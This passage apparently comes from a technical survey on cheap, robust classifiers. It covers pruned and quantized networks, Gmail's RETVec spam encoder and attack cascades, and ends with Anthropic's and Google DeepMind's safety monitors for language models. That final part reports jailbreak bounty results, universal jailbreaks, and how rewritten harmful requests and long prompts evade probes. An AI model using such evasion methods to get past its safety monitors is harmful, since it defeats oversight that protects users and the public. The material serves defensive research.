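Robust accuracy stayed between 22% and 24% throughout. The version with 70% of its weights removed has the highest robust accuracy in the table, but it is useless because it does no better than guessing among the four movements, which is right 25% of the time. The other network, ShallowConvNet, kept about 42% robust accuracy whether Rehman and Shafique pruned half its weights, rounded them to 8 bits or left the network unchanged.

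Attacks designed on the full-precision EEGNet reduced the 8-bit versions to 22.8% and 22.7%. Because these attacks did slightly less damage than direct ones, hidden gradients don't explain the results. Keeping the deployed version secret would protect it very little, since an attacker who has only the full-precision network can attack the 8-bit one almost as well. Against the half-pruned network, attacks designed on the full network were 96% as effective as direct attacks.

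All versions were quite easy to evade, since Rehman and Shafique didn't use adversarial training. Their study therefore can't show whether 8-bit rounding preserves the robustness a network gains from such training. When Sehwag and colleagues rounded HYDRA's pruned robust networks to 8 bits, the networks lost less than half a point of clean and robust accuracy. Certificates can be more fragile, as Xu and Singh found when they rounded networks they hadn't trained for rounding.

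Rehman and Shafique also ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The networks' decisions matched those of the simulated versions in 95% to 98% of cases, with or without an attack. ShallowConvNet ran 26% faster than at full precision and used 21% less power. EEGNet took more than twice as long as at full precision, probably because the software couldn't run one of its layers in 8 bits and had to keep converting between formats. Quantizing EEGNet saved memory but had no effect on security.

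### Robust networks on faulty hardware

Some low-power chips store weights in components that can fail, which leaves a weight stuck at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated this in a network with three convolutional layers, trained on handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. They pruned up to 80% of the weights, retrained the network, and then set a random selection of the remaining weights to zero.

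Without faults, pruning barely changed accuracy under PGD, which was 91.2% for the full network and 89.6% with 80% of the weights removed. But when 80% of the remaining weights failed, accuracy fell to about 12% at every pruning level, close to guessing among ten digits. A fault that fixes a weight at zero has the same immediate effect as pruning it, but faults affect large and small weights alike, and the network isn't retrained afterwards.

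The clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks began to fall at lower fault rates than that of ordinary networks, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training places the decision boundary so precisely that damaged weights easily move it back towards the data, but they didn't test this explanation.

The results don't show whether pruning makes a robust network more or less tolerant of faults. With 40% of the weights failing, clean accuracy over five runs averaged 70% without pruning, 94% with 40% pruning and 72% with 80% pruning. The standard deviation for the unpruned network was 31 points, so which weights happened to fail mattered more than how many were pruned.

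## Evidence from filters in use

A company's report on its own filter can show that a simple classifier works well enough against real attackers to be worth keeping, and roughly how much computation it uses. It is much weaker evidence about why the classifier works, because it usually doesn't include a comparison with a more computationally intensive filter on the same traffic. The company also chooses which figures to publish, and often gives a percentage improvement without the starting rate.

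### A small text encoder in Gmail

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a component called a vectorizer first turns words into lists of numbers. SentencePiece, a common vectorizer, splits text into fragments and looks up each one in a table. A table with 32,000 fragments and 256 numbers for each has about 8 million parameters. A misspelled word splits into different fragments from the correct one, so spammers can easily change the filter's input.

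*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the table with two steps. The first writes up to 16 characters of each word as 24-bit binary numbers and needs no training. The second, a network with 230,000 parameters, condenses the resulting 384 bits into 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, with up to a quarter of the characters altered, so that different spellings of a word get similar numbers. RETVec takes up less than 1 MB.

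To test it under attack, they trained a small text classifier to sort news articles into four topics, then ran three published attacks that alter characters. The table gives the average results and the total processor time for converting a separate collection of product reviews.

| Vectorizer | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Processor time (core-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
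| SentencePiece | 8 million | 89.8% | 25.8% | 1,087 |
| RETVec, first step only | 0 | 93.0% | 50.6% | 1,015 |
| RETVec, both steps | 230,000 | 93.7% | 51.7% | 4,789 |

Nearly all of the improvement under attack came from the first step, which has no trained parameters. The second step helped more with random misspellings, but it raised total processor time to more than four times that of SentencePiece. RETVec still finished sooner on the 16-core test machine because it used about eight cores at once. On a battery-powered device, total processor time may matter more than the parameter count.

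Google (2023) announced that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec had improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the use of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, by 83%. The 38% is probably the reduction in missed spam, since Gmail can't be catching 38% more spam overall. In an offline test, Bursztein and colleagues changed only the vectorizer in a spam model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the model with RETVec caught about 0.51 percentage points more spam, which was 38% of the spam the old version had missed. The old version must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

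Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* gives a third figure, a fall of nearly 18% in missed spam. The gap from the 38% may be because the 38% applies at a fixed false-alarm rate, while Google used part of the improvement in Gmail to reduce false alarms. Google's announcement doesn't include the starting rates needed to check this.

RETVec improved the filter while reducing its computation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that simplicity reduces security, because the old Transformer (the main neural network that reads the encoded text) was bigger than it needed to be once the encoding improved. Google attributes the savings partly to a smaller Transformer, which did as well as the larger one or better. Google also moved some of the work from the TPUs to ordinary processors, so the total computation probably fell by less than 83%.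 In the offline test, where the rest of the model stayed the same, latency fell by 30%.

The Gmail figures are good evidence that an inefficient filter can be improved to catch more spam with less computation. They don't show how much more Google could shrink the filter before it caught less spam, or whether a larger model with the same encoder would catch more. RETVec's protection is also limited to changes in spelling, so there is no reason to expect it to resist the synonyms that Li and Vorobeychik considered.

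### What attackers do in practice

Altered spelling is much cruder than the attacks in most experiments. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attacks are typically this crude, and that real attackers mostly guess. The team included people from Meta and Norton as well as universities.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of an attack that used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and left them for human analysts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks known for decades.

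This sample could easily have missed sophisticated attacks. It contained only pages whose scores were close to the threshold, and an attacker with a good optimization method could push a page's score far past it. The detector would then clear the page with high confidence, so no analyst would look at it. An incident database has a similar gap, since it can include an attack only after someone has noticed it and worked out how it was done. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

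Their economic argument is stronger. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told them in an online discussion that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognizable pattern, not finding the best alteration. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If the contest had ranked them by labor cost, the third-place team might have beaten the winner.

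Researchers rarely measure that kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

Most real attackers therefore know less than worst-case budgets assume, and many make larger changes than those budgets allow. A phishing page written from scratch can differ from every page in the training data by far more than the fifteen features it took to weaken Sec-SVM. A designer with little computation to spare may get more protection from frequent updates and from features that still work on new pages than from resistance to small optimized changes.

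*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders normally can't inspect such a detector or send it test queries, so the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks not worth their high cost. The argument is weaker for a classifier on a phone, because the phone's owner can copy it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

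Attackers also don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Real attackers may avoid more elaborate methods only because simple ones still work. If so, a worst-case test is a poor estimate of current losses but a reasonable warning of what attackers could do once simple methods fail.

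### A cheap filter in front of a costly one

Large services often combine several filters, for example in a cascade. Suppose the first stage takes 1 unit of computation per input and passes the doubtful 2% to a second stage that takes 100. The average is

$$1+0.02\times100=3$$

units per input, compared with 100 if the second stage read everything. But if an attacker gets 10% of malicious inputs past the first stage, no second stage can recover them. The cascade then catches at most 90% of malicious inputs, however good its second stage is.

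The designer can lower the first stage's threshold so that it passes on more inputs. If it passes on 10% of them, the average computation rises to 11 units, but the first stage misses fewer malicious inputs. A false alarm at this stage only adds computation, since the second stage can still clear the input, so the first stage can run at a false-alarm rate that would make a filter useless on its own. The false-alarm rates of up to 10% in Demontis, Russu and colleagues' spam tests would suit a first stage.

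Facebook filters spam in layers. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers block large-scale attacks, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. Each layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past every layer. Facebook also responds after a delay, which makes it harder for spammers to learn from failed attempts.

These designs have very different error rates. Suppose two stages each catch 90% of malicious inputs and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. If either stage can block an input, together they catch 99% and wrongly block about 2%. If the second stage sees only what the first one flags, and both must agree, they catch 81% and wrongly block 0.01%. The errors of real filters are rarely independent, because filters often misclassify the same inputs, so both designs would probably reduce errors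 less than these figures suggest.

### Attacks that raise the computing cost

A single neural network can save computation in much the same way. An early-exit network has a small classifier after each of several groups of layers. If an early classifier is confident enough, the network outputs that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. Suppose four groups each take the same amount of computation, and 80% of inputs exit after the first while the rest go through all four. An input then goes through 1.6 groups on average instead of four. *Triple Wins* (2020), by Hu and colleagues, proposes to improve accuracy, robustness and efficiency together by adapting the computation to each input.

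The amount of computation saved depends on the input, so an attacker can try to eliminate the savings by finding a change that leaves every early classifier with low confidence. The final label may still be correct, so a test that measures only robust accuracy could miss the attack.

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested such attacks on four early-exit networks, including one based on MobileNet, using two datasets of small images. The attacks removed 90% to 100% of the savings from early exits. In a typical setup for small connected devices, they made the network 1.5 to 5 times slower.

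Cascades have the same weakness. In the example that averages 3 units of compute per input, suppose that 5% of the traffic comes from an attacker whose inputs always reach the second stage. Each of those inputs takes 101 units, so the average rises to 7.9, more than double, even if none of them gets past the filter. If the service lets inputs through whenever the second stage is too busy, the attacker can also use the overload to evade the filter.

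A designer therefore has to decide whether the limit $B$ on computation applies to the average input or to the worst one. Once a linear filter has extracted a fixed number of features, it takes about the same time to score any input, so an attacker can't slow down the scoring. A cascade or an early-exit network that meets the limit only on average needs spare capacity or a way to handle overload without letting malicious inputs through.

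### Monitors for language models

Companies that run large language models now use classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. These classifiers read every conversation, so the computation they need grows with traffic. Ball and colleagues proved that for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can catch every harmful prompt.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a defence that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model past its safeguards. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a constitution, a written list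 of permitted and forbidden topics.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the software around the classifier, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues' point that the model is only one component of a system.

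That early version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers, which raised the share of Claude.ai traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. However, the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the earlier, more cautious version.

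#### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the defence needs. They first replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, which increased the computation. They then put a classifier about a third as large in front of it to form a cascade. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a linear classifier whose features are activations, the internal values that the protected model computes anyway.

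The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to the protected model. A high-risk attack is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
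| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Part of the saving came from replacing wasteful components, as in Gmail. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer version of the larger classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. The first stage processed all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. Since the first stage used a third as much compute per conversation as the second, it accounted for about 77% of the total ($0.33$ out of $0.33+0.10$).

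Replacing that stage with the probe removed most of the remaining computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe needs so few because its features are activations that the language model has to compute anyway, whereas Drebin's features take extra computation. Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns separate filters that are much faster than the model, and the probe isn't one of these because it relies on the model's own activations.

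Training the probe took some care, because the labels describe whole conversations while the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to be suspicious of that beginning. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

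where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless get little weight, so the probe isn't penalized for passing a harmless opening. In a harmless conversation, a single stretch with a high score gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, nearly as few as the larger separate classifier, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe shared fewer errors with the separate classifiers than they shared with each other, so averaging the scores of the probe and a classifier worked better than using either alone. The final system averages the two scores for the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on to the classifier.

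#### How much the outside testing shows

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which worked on some of the questions but not all eight. It is the most robust of the four systems by attacks found per query, but that ranking depends on very few attacks. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. The results are good evidence that the final system, which uses less compute, isn't much worse than its predecessors, but weak evidence that it is better.

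Testers in the reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds an attack therefore depends partly on who does the testing, just as measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

Most of the reported drop in refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but they measured 0.073% for the previous generation. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It includes any requests that the system was right to flag, so the rate of false refusals is at most one in 2,000.

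If the previous generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the protected model's compute, 3.5% of that overhead would be less than 1% of the model's compute. This is a rough estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues' baseline classifiers may not have had the same overhead as those Sharma and colleagues measured.

#### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind, which used the results to deploy probes in Gemini, Google's language model. The probes are meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to classify because people who defend computers ask very similar questions.

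The probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a language model needs to read the same prompts. However, a simple linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly affects the result. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Herzog and colleagues used a maximum in their malware detector for much the same reason.

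Taking a maximum can also raise the false alarm rate, because a longer prompt contains more windows that might score highly by chance. One such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The table gives error rates in percent for two probes and for two versions of Gemini that Kramár and colleagues instructed to act as classifiers. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

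| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Preferred probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

Kramár and colleagues trained their preferred probe only on short prompts. Overall, it did better than Flash-Lite, the smallest language model they tried, and somewhat worse than Flash. Another probe, trained on long prompts as well, had a lower overall error, 2.4%, but training it took 22 times as much computation. In this case, combining scores in the right way worked almost as well as training on long prompts.

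They also built a cascade that differs from Anthropic's in one respect. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

None of this made the monitors robust to attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests, then checked that the answers to the new versions were still harmful. The preferred probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%, which suggests that the simpler classifier is less secure. But the difference in computation explains at most part of this gap, because the classifiers also have different false-alarm rates and those that use more computation don't always miss fewer attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more to run than Flash,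 missed 34%, while a probe of the same type as the preferred one, with a different rule for combining scores, missed 23%.
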